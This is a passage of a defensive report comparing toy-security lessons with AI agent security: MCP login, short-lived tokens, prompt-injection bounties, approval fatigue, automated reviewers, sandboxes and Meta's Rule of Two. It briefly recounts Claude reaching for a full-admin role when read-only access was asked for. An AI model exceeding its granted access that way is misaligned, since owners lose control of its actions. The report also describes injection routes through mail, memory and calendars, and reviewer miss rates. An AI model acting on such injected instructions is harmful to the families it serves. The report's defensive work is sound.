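Zhou and colleagues note that MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Its developers adopted OAuth in March 2025 and have tightened the login rules several times since. In June 2025, the protocol began requiring agents to name the server they want to use, so that a malicious server cannot obtain keys that work on other servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the protocol's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 revision also requires agents to check which login service has answered them and bars them from reusing one service's credentials at another.

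Suppose a parent connects an agent to a remote calendar server:

1. The agent contacts the server, which refuses the request and tells the agent which login service to use and which permissions it needs.
2. The agent opens a browser page, where the parent logs in and approves the access.
3. The login service gives the agent a token, a temporary key that works only for the calendar server.
4. The agent sends the token with every request, and the server must reject any token that a login service issued for a different server.

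The agent never sees the parent's password. The check in the last step also stops a dishonest recipe server from using a token it received from an agent to access the calendar.

These protections depend on the server's developer choosing to use them, because authorisation is still "OPTIONAL" in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Leaving it optional is reasonable for a server that publishes recipes or a program that runs only on its owner's computer, but harder to defend for a remote server that holds private records.

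Of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed in May 2026, 30.45 per cent used OAuth, 29 per cent relied on a fixed key and the rest had no login. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* shows more clearly what a stranger could get. About 70 per cent of the exposed servers it studied listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42 per cent returned real data when called, and about 10 per cent led to a sensitive system. One server disclosed a named person's retirement-account balance.

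It is unclear how quickly servers are adopting the newer rules. Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers used the original 2024 version, while Censys found 89.4 per cent on the March 2025 version. A server normally replies in the version the caller proposes, if it supports that version, so the scanners' requests may explain the difference.

Login by default has only partly carried over to agents. OpenClaw now requires a login on its gateway, but the standard that connects agents to other systems does not require one.

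### Secrets and short-lived keys

Genesis shipped the same decryption key in every copy of Cayla's app, and ToyTalk did much the same with a password in Hello Barbie's app. Agents can use short-lived tokens instead, which are a clear improvement. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), by a company that sells login software, explains that each token is valid for one server, so the agent needs no password or long-lived key. A thief who copies a calendar token can use it only on the calendar, and only until it expires. The weak point is the refresh token, a longer-lasting key that some agents hold to obtain new tokens. Agents must keep refresh tokens confidential, but malware on the owner's computer could still copy them.

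Under the MCP standard, local servers should take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on instead of using OAuth. The harmful ClawHub skills that looked for passwords and service keys searched computers of this kind.

Wiz also found a fault that good key storage does not fix. Some servers required no login but used stored credentials to open a company's database, so strangers could get in without ever seeing the credentials. These requests looked like ordinary traffic and raised no alarm. Wiz recommends giving such servers only the database permissions they need, which would limit the damage even if somebody forgot to require a login.

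Short-lived keys have partly carried over. They are a standard part of the newer systems, but in May nearly as many servers used fixed keys as used OAuth.

### Reports and bounties

Stone and Gevers could not get an answer from Spiral Toys, while ToyTalk paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. The large AI companies now handle outside reports much as ToyTalk did. Anthropic promises in the May 2026 version of its bounty policy to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against good-faith researchers.

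The companies are more cautious about prompt injection, and mostly pay for the harm it causes, not for the trick itself:

- **OpenAI.** Under the programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, text from an attacker qualifies if it can hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive data. It must work at least half the time.
- **Google.** SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injection is out of scope, but that attacks which change a victim's account or leak data are eligible. The distinction is clearer in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, which lists an injection that unlocks somebody's door among the qualifying examples.
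- **GitHub.** Under its bounty rules, GitHub pays only if an injection has a concrete security effect, such as exposing another customer's data. If the user approved the change, GitHub treats the outcome as the user's decision.
- **Anthropic.** It excludes jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, but gives a separate address for reporting them. It accepts reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, but warned in May that it would probably close many as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix.

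OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious attacks. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who exposed 1,000 agents to it could expect about 100 successes.

Companies also do not always warn users after paying for a bug report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* covers the attack on three coding agents through GitHub comments. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub $500, while Google's payment is unknown. None published an advisory, so people running older versions might not have known to update.

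This practice has carried over at the largest companies. Smaller makers vary, as Bondu's ten-minute response and Energize Lab's silence showed.

### Updates

Updates have carried over well for agents that companies host, as Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak showed, whereas the CloudPets toys kept their Bluetooth fault.

People who run their own agents have to install updates themselves, as do operators of the tool servers that agents call. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in automatic registration, which lets an unknown program sign itself up with a login service, on 96.6 per cent of the OAuth servers they tested. The July revision of MCP discourages this method and favours a safer one, but the old method still works for compatibility. MCP's developers now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which helps people who maintain software but means that an improved standard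 can take more than a year to protect users.

### Keeping less data

VTech's intruder could take a year of family messages because the company had kept them. The practice of keeping less data has hardly carried over to agents, because memory is one of their main selling points. An assistant that remembers a child's allergy or a preferred airline is more useful than one that has to ask again.

Stored memory is also becoming a separate service. In April 2026, Censys identified 642 MCP services on the public internet that appeared to offer memory for agents, about 5 per cent of the MCP services it found. Censys judged this by the names of the services' tools and did not open the services, so some may have been empty or protected. Anthropic lists planting false entries in an agent's memory among the threats it studies. Eiliko showed how such entries can affect a toy.

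Agent developers, like makers of AI toys, could store short facts instead of whole conversations, delete them after a set period, and let the owner read and correct them. There is even less reason for an agent with access to a mailbox to keep copies of the mail, because it can look up old messages.

### The button and the confirmation prompt

Hello Barbie's belt button was the best physical control in any of the toy cases. Software very probably could not press it, and it required nothing extra of the child, who pressed it to talk and did not have to judge whether talking was safe.

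An agent's confirmation prompt appears in software, and the owner has to decide whether an unfamiliar action is safe, often while doing something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The best measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it would not run anything harmful.

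| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers reading the prompt | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by at least one of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. Adding a tired human to the automated check therefore improved it by less than one percentage point. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

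Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A parent might look harder at a payment from the family's bank account. In support of this, Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed before starting a task, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some surely just disliked the plan, but they must have read it. A few prompts about things that matter to the owner probably work better than a constant stream of them.

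A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. OpenAI offers a similar mode, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex.

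In outside tests, the automated reviewer's contribution varied by model. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack agents with instructions hidden in outside content, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without a reviewer, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models. OpenAI's Auto-review made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so the rate may have changed.

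The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The cases were deliberately hard, but a reviewer that misses any of them gives a weaker guarantee than a physical switch. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

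The physical control has therefore only partly carried over. Automated review is a better safeguard than habitual clicking, but software is still making the judgement. The July revision of MCP allows more selective prompts, because a server can pause a task and ask the user to confirm. The database company Supabase plans to use this before running queries that would delete data. Makers could also require a physical key or a fingerprint for payments, which would be closer to Barbie's button.

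### Sandboxes, permissions and skills

Cayla's app could access a phone's photos and files, though it did not need them. The equivalent risk is larger for agents, and developers have several ways to limit it.

A sandbox is an isolated space in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. OpenClaw can run its tools in one, but Sophos, a security company, notes that owners have to switch this on. It also quotes the project's warning that the sandbox "is not a perfect security boundary". Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new ability. A sandbox can protect a family's tax records on the laptop, but an agent that is allowed to send email from inside it can still send emails it shouldn't.

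**Narrow permissions.** MCP's developers recommend that an agent request only the permissions its current task needs and ask for more later. Something outside the model has to enforce this limit. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch. GitHub also warns that a tool's "read-only" label is advice to the agent, which GitHub does not enforce. A family that wants an agent only to read its mail should therefore give it a credential that does not allow sending.

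ClawHub's scanners miss many of the skills that human reviewers would question, and a check at installation is less useful if the skill or tool changes later. An agent could keep the version its owner approved and ask them again before accepting a new one.

Least privilege has partly carried over to agents. There are ways to limit what an agent can access, but most are optional or only recommended, and they take effort that a household is unlikely to make.

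### The Rule of Two

The most practical summary of least privilege for agents is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It assumes that nobody can yet detect prompt injection reliably, and so limits what a fooled agent could do. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes input that may be untrustworthy
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data
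- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An injection can steal private data only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. If a task requires all three capabilities, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta allows an agent to change which capabilities it has during a session, as long as an injection still can't use all three. For example, an agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate and only then open private files.

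Meta based the rule on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta". It acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user can defeat it by blindly confirming a request. Anthropic's experiment suggests that blind confirmation is a serious problem. The rule also relies on developers to decide what counts as trustworthy, which is difficult even for something as ordinary as a mailbox.

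### A household agent

Consider an agent that reads a family's mail, keeps its calendar and can pay bills. It has all three of Meta's properties. Anyone can write to the mailbox, the agent can see private messages and a payment account, and it can send money. Removing any one property makes it safer, at a price:

| What the family removes | What the agent can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
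|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input: it reads only approved senders | Notice a message from a new teacher or club | A criminal takes over an approved sender's account |
| Private data: it sees no old mail, calendar or bank account | Most of its job | Very little |
| Free action: a parent confirms payments and outgoing mail | Pay a bill while the parents are busy | A tired parent approves a false request |

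The last of the three options is the most sensible, and the family can improve it by splitting the work into two sessions. One reads the mail and adds dates to the calendar but has no payment tool. The other can make payments but has no access to the mail, and a parent tells it whom to pay and how much. The bank or payment service, rather than the model, enforces a list of approved payees and a monthly limit.

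Suppose the list of approved payees contains the school, a swimming club and a piano teacher, and the limit is £150. A malicious email tells the agent to pay a stranger. The session that reads the email cannot pay anyone, so the attack fails. A second email claims that the school has changed its bank details. The payment service refuses the new account unless a parent adds it, so the fraud has to deceive a parent, as it did before families had agents. A third email gives £90 as the price of a £30 trip. If the parent copies the figure without checking, the family overpays the school by £60 and can ask for it back.

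Adding a calendar entry counts as a change, so on a strict reading of Meta's rule the mail session also has all three properties. A family could reasonably accept this if the agent can add entries only to a private calendar and cannot invite anyone, because the likely harm is a wrong date. However, an entry's title may contain a stranger's words, as in the attack on Gemini, so the payment session should not read the calendar either.

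Shared memory could undo the separation between the mail and payment sessions. If the mail session stores a stranger's false claim about how to pay the school, and the payment session reads it, the stranger can influence the payment. The payment session should start with no memory, or only with notes that a parent wrote.

The other measures fill different gaps:

- **Login and pairing** stop a stranger from giving the agent orders directly, but not from writing to the mailbox.
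- **Separate short-lived tokens** for mail, calendar and payments mean that a thief who steals one cannot use the others. Malware on the family's laptop might still find all of them.
- **Automatic updates** help most if a company hosts the agent. A family that runs its own has to keep it up to date.
- **Short storage** means that the agent keeps the date of the trip and deletes its copy of the email. The family loses almost nothing, since the original is still in the mailbox.
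- **A sandbox** keeps the agent away from the family's other files. The parents then have to attach a passport scan themselves when a form requires one.
- **Checks on skills** matter least if the agent has only the three tools it needs.

The family gives up the fully unattended service that advertisements for agents tend to promise, but it still gets reminders, a reliable calendar and payments that take perhaps a minute of a parent's time. Parents who see four or five confirmations a month are also more likely to read them than programmers who face dozens or hundreds a day, though Anthropic did not test this.

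Even with every measure in place, the agent could misread a date or, like the one that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, do something its owners would not have approved.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Toy case | Agent equivalent | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login by default | Cayla's open Bluetooth link and CloudPets' open database | OAuth in MCP and a login on OpenClaw's gateway | **Partly carried over.** OpenClaw requires a login, but MCP leaves it optional |
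| Secrets kept out of products | The shared key in Cayla's app and password in Hello Barbie's | Short-lived tokens that work on one server | **Partly carried over.** Many servers still rely on fixed keys |
| Routes for reports | CloudPets' unanswered warnings and ToyTalk's bounty | Bounties at OpenAI, Google, GitHub and Anthropic | **Carried over at large companies.** They limit which prompt injections qualify and do not always warn users |
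| Updates | CloudPets toys that nobody repaired | Fixes on the company's servers | **Carried over for hosted agents.** Owners must update agents they run themselves |
| Keeping less data | VTech's year-old messages | Short summaries, expiry dates and memory that owners can edit | **Mostly not carried over.** Companies sell memory as a feature |
| Physical control | Hello Barbie's belt button | Confirmation prompts and automated review | **Partly carried over.** Automated review is replacing many prompts, but it is still software |
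| Least privilege | Cayla's app, with access to a phone's files | Sandboxes, narrow permissions, skill checks and the Rule of Two | **Partly carried over.** Most of these are optional or only recommended |
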